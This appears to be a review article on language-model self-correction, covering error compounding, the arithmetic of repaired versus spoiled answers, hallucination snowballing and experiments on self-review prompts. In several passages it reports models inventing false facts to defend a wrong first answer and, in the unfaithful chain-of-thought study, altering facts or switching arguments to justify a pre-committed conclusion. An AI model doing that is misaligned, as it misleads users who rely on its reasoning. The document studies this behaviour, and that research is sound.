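# Do language models detect and recover from their own errors in multi-step reasoning?

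## What it takes to recover from an error

Language models can make a mistake at any step of a long calculation, proof or computer program. Researchers call a model's repair of its own output self-correction. They disagree about how well it works, and part of the disagreement is over terminology. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that studies often don't define their research question.

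### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a prominent critic of the method, describes this loop in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* and calls it autoregressive prediction. The model's context is the text it runs on at each pass, made up of the user's question and everything written since.

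Nothing in the generation loop marks a token as provisional. Suppose a user asks how many pencils remain from 17 boxes of 24 after 35 go missing. The product is 408 and the answer is 373. If the model writes 398 for the product, it will naturally subtract 35 next and get 363, which is wrong even though the subtraction is correct. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that the model itself cannot roll back an early local error. It can only write more, such as a sentence withdrawing the 398, and the 398 stays in the context. Every later prediction then starts from a text containing the error and can drift away from what the model would have written after a correct one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem, which is usually called exposure bias. Diffusion language models are an exception. Those in *Corrective Diffusion Language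 Models* (2025) can blank out a doubtful token anywhere in a text and predict it again in place.

The pencil calculation is a very short chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. These steps are ordinary tokens. Later tokens can draw on them, which is why they help and also why they carry errors forward. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A long chain leaves room for the model to check its work and backtrack before it commits to an answer.

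Whether a model recovers from an error depends as much on where the evidence of the error comes from as on the kind of model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model revises an answer with no outside information about whether it is right. External feedback is information about the answer that comes from outside the model, such as a failed software test, a calculator's output or a person's verdict. Some experiments use an oracle label, the known correct answer, to tell the model whether to revise or when to stop. Those experiments don't measure unaided correction, and Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

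A subcall is a separate call to a model, with its own context, that handles one part of a larger problem. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes, the model solves the part in that local context and returns only the answer to the computation that made the call.

### Noticing, locating, repairing, leaving alone

Getting from 363 to 373 takes several distinct abilities. The model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the step where it went wrong, repair that step and whatever depended on it, and leave correct work alone. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) and *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) both separate noticing, locating and repairing. Leaving correct work alone is easier to overlook because it involves no visible action. Huang and colleagues call it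 the key to the whole process, because a reviewer that keeps changing right answers into wrong ones can do more harm than the errors it was supposed to catch.

"Noticing" an error here means only that the model produces a usable sign of trouble, typically a verdict or a sentence of doubt. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) borrows an argument from decision neuroscience that this requires a second source of evaluation, because the signal that selected an answer is by definition strongest for that answer and so cannot also indicate that the answer is wrong. The second source can be inside the model or in a different route to the result. In the pencil problem, one such route is to add the 35 back to 363, which gives 398. Because 398 is not a multiple of 24, this check reveals an error without repeating the original multiplication.

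Locating the error becomes important as reasoning chains get longer. Software around a model can cut off the text at a chosen point, which the model cannot do itself. In the method of Samanta and colleagues, the model names the first faulty step, the software discards everything from there on, and the model continues from the last good step. The method depends on locating the error accurately, because a cut that comes too late leaves the error in the context, and one that comes too early discards correct steps that the model must then get right a second time.

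A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. It might recognise that a bill with a negative total is wrong without knowing which of forty lines of arithmetic caused the error. It might identify the line that depends on a half-remembered date and still not know the right date. Li observes that a model told to solve a problem again may also correct an error by accident, without having recognised it. A model that declared every answer wrong would catch every error but could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A high score for noticing errors is therefore, on its own, little evidence that a model's answers will improve.

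### The compounding argument

If a model had none of these abilities, long tasks would be close to hopeless. LeCun (2024) quantifies this in a well-known argument from his lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI*. If *e* is the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

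The same reasoning applies to steps as well as tokens. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level. For a success rate of one half, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
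|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

LeCun draws a pessimistic conclusion from this arithmetic, while Sinha and colleagues draw a rather hopeful one. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks a model can feasibly complete ten times longer.

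The algebra is undisputed, but it rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state openly and adopt only for illustration: step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the task fail. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) makes the same point about tokens and concludes that the formula may be a poor model of the systems people use. LeCun seems to have been aware of the problem, since *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called independence a strong assumption when presenting the argument in an interview.

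The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant. Differences in difficulty between tasks can be enough to make its predictions wrong. If half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half have 98% accuracy per step, the average accuracy is 99%, but a 100-step task succeeds 57% of the time, where the formula gives 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that error rates also vary within a text, with a small fraction of key tokens accounting for most of the risk. That may well be right, but concentrating the risk in fewer tokens does not by itself improve the odds of success. Ten tokens at 90% accuracy are all correct 35% of the time, slightly less often than the 37% for a hundred tokens at 99%. The objection weakens the case for exponential decay only if risky tokens become rarer as the text grows longer.

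Dependence between steps can also increase errors. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), errors already in the context make later steps more likely to fail. The failure probability at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *k*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the base failure rate and *k* is the context effect. At *q* = 1% and *k* = 2%, the hundredth step fails about 7% of the time. The paper presents this model as an intuition and does not fit it to data. Long running sums are one place to look for the effect in real models.

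When mistakes in the context make later steps less accurate, the model is less likely to recover from an error. The probability of completing all *n* steps without an error is still *p*ⁿ, provided *p* is the accuracy of each step when all previous steps are correct, because a flawless run has no steps that follow a mistake.

The formula is much more sensitive to its assumption that a model never recovers from an error. Miranda sketches an alternative with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at each step. If the chance of slipping is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10%, the probability of being on track settles at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, however long the task. Even a modest ability to recover keeps this probability from falling to zero, while a better *p* alone only slows the fall. This is a little hard to see from LeCun's definition of *e*. If a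 model gives the product as 398 and then corrects it to 373, its text has not left the set of texts that end correctly. For a model that can recover, the relevant *e* therefore counts only the errors it fails to undo.

### Repaired answers against spoiled ones

Recovery has a price, since a model that reopens its work may reopen the parts that were right. The simplest way to count both effects is to look at answers before and after one round of revision. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right to begin with. Let *b*, the spoiling rate, be the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, and *c*, the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that it makes right. Then

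new accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of answers. Several authors have arrived at it using different terms. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures a "confidence level", 1 − *b*, and a "critique score", *c*. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the terms corruption and correction rates, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses harm and recovery.

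Revision raises accuracy only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *ab*, where *a* is the initial accuracy, *b* the spoiling rate and *c* the repair rate. The required repair rate rises with initial accuracy because a more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. Reitich calculates that the repair rate must exceed three times the spoiling rate at 75% initial accuracy and nineteen times at 95%. At 95%, a spoiling rate of 6% lowers accuracy even if the model repairs every wrong answer.

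If a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right, and revision spoils 5% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones, it loses 40 correct answers and gains 60, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. A model that starts at 95% with the same two rates loses 4.75 percentage points and gains 1.5, ending just under 92%. The rates are identical, but the totals alone would make the better model look worse at correcting itself.

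If the rates stay the same from round to round, repeated revision brings accuracy towards a limit of *c*/(*b* + *c*), the same expression as in the two-state chain above. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit. In the example, it is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. The model that began at 80% rises towards it (82% after one round, 83.3% after two), and the model that began at 95% falls towards it, because the limit doesn't depend on starting accuracy. The limit is also the break-even point, so revision helps exactly those models that start below it. If an oracle label stops the process once an answer is right, no right answer can be spoiled, so *b* is zero and the limit is 100% for any repair rate above zero. Results obtained with such labels therefore overstate how well a method would do without them.

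It is generous to assume that *b* and *c* stay constant across rounds. The first round tends to repair the easier mistakes and leave the harder ones, so *c* should fall in later rounds. Reitich also insists that both rates belong to a particular combination of model, instruction, tasks and extra information, rather than to the model alone. Rewording the request may change both.

A useful baseline is a model that solves every problem again without using its first answer, with the same chance of success. It corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so its average accuracy stays the same. Doing better requires some information about which answers are wrong, and in intrinsic self-correction this can only come from the model that produced them. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer on the first attempt. One possible reason is that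 checking can be easier than solving, as with the multiple of 24, but this varies from task to task.

Error recovery matters most in recursive schemes, where a model calls itself on pieces of a long input. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes one such scheme. If the higher-level calls repair more errors than they introduce, a long computation can succeed with unreliable parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes error correction in digital communication and computing in the same way. If the higher-level calls don't achieve this, a subcall's wrong answer passes upward without the working that might have revealed the error, and *p*ⁿ applies to the whole tree of calls.

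## Wrong first answers defended with invented facts

A language model can give a wrong answer and then support it with false statements that it would reject if asked about them separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this hallucination snowballing. Researchers often attribute hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to gaps in what the model learned in training. Snowballing suggests another cause, since the model can recognise these statements as false and apparently makes them to stay consistent with what it has already written. The models in the paper are long out of date, but its method is still a clear way to test whether a model can recognise its own false claims.

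### Putting a model's claims back to it

Zhang and colleagues built three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer is always yes. The second asks whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer is always no. The third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The answer is again always no. This design makes errors easy to check, because a model that answers wrongly usually has to invent a pair of factors, a senator's education or a flight that isn't on the list.

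When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

They repeated this check for every wrong answer. For the primes and senators, they had ChatGPT extract the factors or the senator's name from the wrong answer, and they found no extraction errors in samples of 30. They picked out the nonexistent flights by hand. Then, in a new session without the original wrong answer in context, they asked the model that had made each claim a simple question about it, such as whether 9791 is divisible by 13. They counted a false claim as snowballed only if the model now rejected it.

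| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 (97%) | 442 of 500 | 417 (94%) |
| Primes | 339 of 500 | 125 (37%) | 374 of 500 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 (64%) | 435 of 500 | 323 (74%) |

In the paper's headline figures, which are averages over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. (The 67% relies on a printed figure of 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator set, which doesn't match the count of 98 out of 153.) ChatGPT's results varied widely between tasks. It accepted nearly two-thirds of its false factorisations even in a new session, so weak arithmetic explains those errors well enough.

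The test also lacks a control, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected true claims. The right verdict on every false claim was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" to such questions would score well without recognising that the claims were false. ChatGPT's 37% on primes shows that it had no such general tendency, but GPT-4's higher scores are harder to interpret.

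### Committing in the first word

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the first word of the answer. GPT-4 began its answers with yes or no 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. Both models are transformers, the standard network design for language models, which compute each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal implies that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, one pass is not enough to test primes or trace connections when the problem can be arbitrarily large. The model therefore has to partly guess the first word, and a coherent continuation then has to justify that guess.

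This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The theoretical limit applies only above a certain problem size, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, and it doesn't show that a five-digit number or a list of 12 flights is too large. It also doesn't explain the error rates. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, but GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of the questions and ChatGPT on 60%, so something must have biased GPT-4 towards the wrong answer. Base rates may be part of the reason. Only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so guessing "no" is usually right for a number picked at random from that range, but it is always wrong when every number in the set is prime.

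OpenAI did not give Zhang and colleagues access to the probabilities behind these first words. Yeom, Sok and colleagues measured such probabilities in nine open models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network (*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 2026). They asked each model 3,000 short factual questions. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the model had given at least a fifth of the probability to first tokens that fit the right answer.

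This is weaker evidence that the right answer was available than it seems, because in about four-fifths of these cases the model chose a fitting first token and went wrong afterwards. In one example it answered Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith, and getting the first name right is little evidence that it had the full answer available. The cases in which the first token was already wrong are closer to what Zhang and colleagues describe, and they made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

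### What prompting and sampling changed

If models make these errors because they answer too early, reasoning before answering should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. With this prompt, the average error rate fell from 83% to 4% for GPT-4 and from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT, and both models answered every senator question correctly.

With this prompt, GPT-4 made 58 errors on 1,500 questions, and 55 of them involved a claim that it could recognise as false. The paper therefore reports a snowballing rate of about 95%, but this is a share of the remaining errors. As a share of all questions, snowballing fell from 72% to under 4%.

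The remaining errors show that a model can also commit to a false claim in the middle of a chain of thought. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were two. Its next step relied on the third flight. When asked about that flight in a new session, ChatGPT rejected it.

In the conference version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) found that the prompt was less reliable than this suggests. They added LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which recognised 94% of its false claims. Its average error rate was 67% with or without the step-by-step prompt. They also combined questions in threes, for example by asking whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-4 got 57% of these wrong and ChatGPT 60%, even with the prompt. They read the outputs and found that the models were again committing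 to answers too early.

Three questions offer more chances of error than one, but this accounts for only part of the increase. GPT-4 got 7.4% of single primes wrong with the prompt, so three independent attempts would include an error about 21% of the time, but its error rate on the combined prime questions was 70%. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the example printed in the paper includes 2171, which is not prime (13 × 167).

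Changing how the software picks tokens made little difference overall. GPT-4's error rate was 83% at temperature 0, where the most probable token is always picked, and 82% at 0.9, where other tokens are sometimes picked. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and chooses the most probable overall, so in principle it could abandon an opening "no" that leads to an awkward explanation. With ten candidates, LLaMA-2-70B-chat's error rate fell from 50% to 35% on primes but rose from 53% to 73% on senators, and its average did not change. Beam search may not have helped overall because text containing an invented senator can still be very probable.

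The wrong answers persisted in later models that answered directly. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024, the then-current GPT-4 was wrong on 76% of the questions and recognised 93% of its false claims. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 14 models and told them to begin with yes or no. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time and Meta's Llama-3-70B 87%. The researchers didn't test whether the models could recognise their false claims.

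### False claims that follow false claims

Yes/no puzzles are an unusual use of a language model. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studies long factual answers, such as biographies, from open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's model Claude split each answer into separate claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or unsupported. The paper counts every unsupported claim as a fabrication, though some may be true.

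Chakrabarti then compares how often a claim is false after a true claim and after a false one. Subject matter is a confounder, because a model with no information about a person will get every claim wrong. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti limits the main comparison to answers with both true and false claims. The comparison covers four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
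|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

A claim is therefore more likely to be false when the previous one is false, by a factor that grows with model size. This is weaker evidence of snowballing than the new-session test, because nobody asked the models whether they could recognise the claims as false. Difficulty also varies within an answer. A model may know a scientist's discoveries well but the scientist's childhood poorly, so false claims about the childhood will cluster whether or not one causes the next.

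Chakrabarti's explanation relies on comparing the model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. The paper calls the stronger model an oracle, but this is not an oracle label, since a larger model can also be wrong. For each possible next token *x*, the disagreement between the two is

δ(*x*) = log *p*_M(*x*) − log *p*_O(*x*),

where *p*_M is the probability from the model under study and *p*_O the probability from the stronger model. The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is called the bias, and its variance is called the risk. By a standard identity, the average of δ² equals the squared bias plus the risk.

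Suppose the model gives two possible birth years a probability of 0.5 each, while the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for the first year and 1.61 for the second. The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the risk is 1.21. If the stronger model had also given each year 0.5, the bias and the risk would both be zero. The first model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy (spread) of its probabilities, would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine the size of the risk.

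On this account, the model could write either year before it samples a token. If it samples the wrong one, that year biases everything it writes afterwards.

To test whether risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti ran the stronger model alongside the weaker one. Wherever the stronger model clearly favoured a token that the weaker one underrated, software adjusted the weaker model's probabilities for two tokens. This reduced the risk without changing the bias. It lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share fell from 35% to 13%.

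The effects are large, but the samples are small, with about 20 answers for each Qwen3 model. Chakrabarti also tried several versions of the adjustment and reports the best one for each model. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling rather than a usable method, since anyone who can run the stronger model could use its answers instead. The intervention also relies on external feedback, because the information about which tokens to avoid comes from another model. The result supports the idea that a few bad draws do lasting damage, but it doesn't show a model repairing its own errors.

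A second version, which adjusts only the text between one false claim and the next, prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This result is less convincing because Chakrabarti chose passages in which the second claim was false, so any change to the text, even a random one, could only have lowered the error rate.

### Why the model's uncertainty misses later errors

A model could in principle catch its errors by monitoring its own uncertainty, but Chakrabarti finds that this signal fades quickly. When a Qwen3 model begins its first false claim, entropy and risk both jump. The extra entropy halves in less than one token, while the extra risk takes about three to five tokens to halve. A plausible explanation is that a model may be uncertain which university to name, for example, but once it has named one, the rest of the sentence is easy to predict.

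The difference is real but short-lived. According to the paper's figures, risk soon settles within 10% of its earlier level in all four models, while entropy settles 11% to 45% above its earlier level. The data are therefore better evidence for a blind spot of a few tokens than for a hidden risk that lasts for the rest of the answer.

Chakrabarti also tests semantic entropy, a common way to detect hallucinations. It samples many answers to the same prompt and measures how much they disagree about a claim. False claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28% to 34% lower than the first false claim in a run. Lower scores make these later claims harder to detect, and they were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

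The low scores may have a simpler explanation than misplaced confidence. In this version of the method, each sampled answer can support a claim, contradict it or be neutral. If a claim elaborates on an invented detail, the other answers probably won't mention it, so they would all be neutral and the measured disagreement would be zero. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it doesn't show how many false claims a detector would miss in practice.

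### Whether bigger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti's data mostly show that larger models are more reliable in the ordinary sense of the word, although the paper's abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable." As Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of false claims after a true claim fell from 74% to 29%, and the rate after a false claim fell from 80% to 50%.

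The ratio between the two rates rose because the rate of false claims after a true one fell faster than the rate after a false one. The ratio is also limited when the first rate is high. If 74% of claims after a true one are false, the ratio cannot exceed 1.35, even if every claim after a false one is also false. The difference between the two rates grew from the smallest model to the second smallest, then stayed at about 20 percentage points.

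The paper's other main measure has the same problem. Chakrabarti estimates the share of false claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase in that share by the end. On a set of general factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model started at 63%, with a relative increase of 14%, while the largest started at 11%, with a relative increase of 153%. These figures imply that the share at the end was about 72% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest, so the largest model still made a much smaller share of false claims despite its greater relative increase.

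Averaged over whole answers to these questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37% to 75% across the model family. The exceptions were at the top of the size range, where the share fell between the 14-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion one, from 67% to 65% on biographies and from 42% to 37% on topics from real chatbot conversations.

Yeom and colleagues give better evidence that some kinds of error grow with model size. Between the smallest and largest Llama models they tested, wrong answers fell from 2,559 to 1,659 out of 3,000. But the number of wrong answers given despite substantial probability on the right one rose from 401 to 780, though this count includes cases like the Adam Levine one. They attribute the rise to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which they say makes larger models concentrate more probability on a single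 token.

A narrower version of Chakrabarti's claim holds. Among the four Qwen3 models in the table, the ratio of the chance of a false claim after another false claim to the chance after a true one grows with model size. Larger models are still less likely to follow one false claim with another. The paper reports about six false claims that directly followed another for every first false claim in the smallest Qwen3, and about two in the 8-billion-parameter model.

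### Evidence from newer models

Chakrabarti ran every model with its reasoning mode off and excluded chains of thought from the study. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the new-session test on a reasoning model. The step-by-step results suggest that snowballing from a hasty first word should be much rarer in these models, since they reason before they answer. They are weaker evidence about errors that arise within a long chain. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, still lists the reuse of errors as a hypothesis and notes that longer chains also give models more chances to correct them.

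The closest evidence is *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested recent models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Hallucination rates are high because the questions are deliberately hard and, outside programming, a claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't support it. Larger and newer models did better. Without web search, the average rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 54% but made no real difference for DeepSeek's model.

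In the tasks that required citations, error rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, in which earlier errors in the context make new ones more likely. In programming, however, error rates fell from turn to turn as the questions became narrower. The user's next question can apparently matter as much as the errors already in the conversation.

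*PHRBench* (2026) planted false statements in prompts for 18 models, so the errors were not the models' own. Larger models in several families lost more accuracy but remained more accurate overall, and they corrected the false statement more often. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with accuracy falling from 62% to 45%, below the 48% of the much older GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2's answers averaged about 45 tokens, so this wasn't a test of long written reasoning. In 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer.

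Reasoning before answering doesn't always prevent a model from defending a conclusion it already favours. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave 15 leading models, including some reasoning models, pairs of yes-or-no comparison questions with opposite correct answers. Some models answered no to both and justified it by switching arguments or altering facts. Inconsistent recall could explain some of these contradictions, but the paper argues that the biases are too systematic for recall to explain them all. Where bias is the cause, the model commits to an answer before it writes its reasoning, so moving the yes or no to the end would not remove that commitment.

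## Asking a model to review its own answer

In March 2023, three papers reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used the same model to write an answer, give feedback on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

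The gain depended heavily on the task and was largest on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as chatbot replies. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its originals in 74.6% of votes. On grade-school maths, no model gained more than 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to poor error detection, since ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

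Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, reported gains on maths. After the model's first answer, they told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then to improve the answer based on those problems. GPT-3.5 improved on all eight of their reasoning tests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 78% to 85%. *Reflexion* (2023) describes a model that turns a success or failure signal into a written note for its next attempt. The paper reports a 20% improvement on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

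Both of these reasoning results relied on oracle labels. Kim and colleagues ended the review as soon as the answer matched the correct one. They acknowledge that without this check, review did only as well as the ordinary prompt on half of the tests and worse on the others. Kamoi and colleagues point out that the feedback in Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

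### Review without the correct answer

Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with and without oracle labels. The model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and then answered again with that review in context. It did this for up to two rounds. They used three tests: GSM8K, with 1,319 problems; CommonSenseQA, with 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 a random 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

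| Model and test | First answer | Review with oracle labels | Review alone, round 1 | Review alone, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
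| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Self-review raised every score when oracle labels were available and raised none otherwise. Two more models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, also lost accuracy. Llama-2 had the largest drop, from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds of review.

Even the gains with oracle labels are weak evidence of correction on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program could use the labels to keep GPT-3.5's right answers and replace each wrong one with a random untried option. After two rounds, it would have fixed half of the wrong answers and would score about 88%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7% with oracle labels.

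When GPT-3.5 reviewed its CommonSenseQA answers without labels, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so the review changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem relevant to the question, so a model prompted to look for problems can easily produce a reason to switch.

GPT-4 initially got 191 GSM8K questions right and 9 wrong, an accuracy of 95.5%. For review to help, the repair rate had to be more than 21 times the spoiling rate. After the first round of review, GPT-4 had eight fewer right answers, so it had spoiled between 8 and 17 of the original 191, or 4% to 9%, depending on how many of the 9 wrong answers it repaired.

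A model can correct its answer without understanding its mistake. In one GSM8K problem, Christina has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the missing guests twice and answered $18. On review it gave the right answer, $24, but misidentified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which comes straight from the question. The experiment still counts this as a successful correction.

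### Equal numbers of calls and equally good prompts

Reviewing an answer takes extra calls to the model, which a user could instead use for new attempts. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and then revise their own.

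In one experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered every GSM8K problem and debated their answers for two rounds. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% after six responses per problem and 83.0% after nine. Majority voting without debate did better, reaching 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine.

Voting over three answers gave 82.5%, so having the copies read one another's work during debate added little. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better described as a kind of voting than as correction.

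Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier experiments had started from weak first prompts. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly require the model to use all of them, but in the feedback step the model had to identify any that were missing. Revision raised the share of concepts used from 44% to 67%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

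Kamoi and colleagues found the same problem in other tasks. Some Self-Refine prompts contained mislabeled examples, but only in the step that produced the first answer. Several studies of toxic text included the instruction to produce harmless output only in the revision step. These experiments show that better instructions help, but they don't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

### Whether the wording was to blame

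A model told to "find problems" in its answer may report some even when there are none. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) that this wording, together with random sampling, caused much of the loss of accuracy that Huang and colleagues saw.

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field" to a CommonSenseQA question about where to find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether "field" was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

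Liu and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions at temperature 0. They compared the "find problems" wording with a version asking whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and with a neutral version that used neither word. The scores are averages over all questions.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
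| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

The wording of the prompt clearly matters. The neutral prompt removed the losses, and Huang and colleagues themselves found only a small loss when they told GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a percentage point, or one question in 200.

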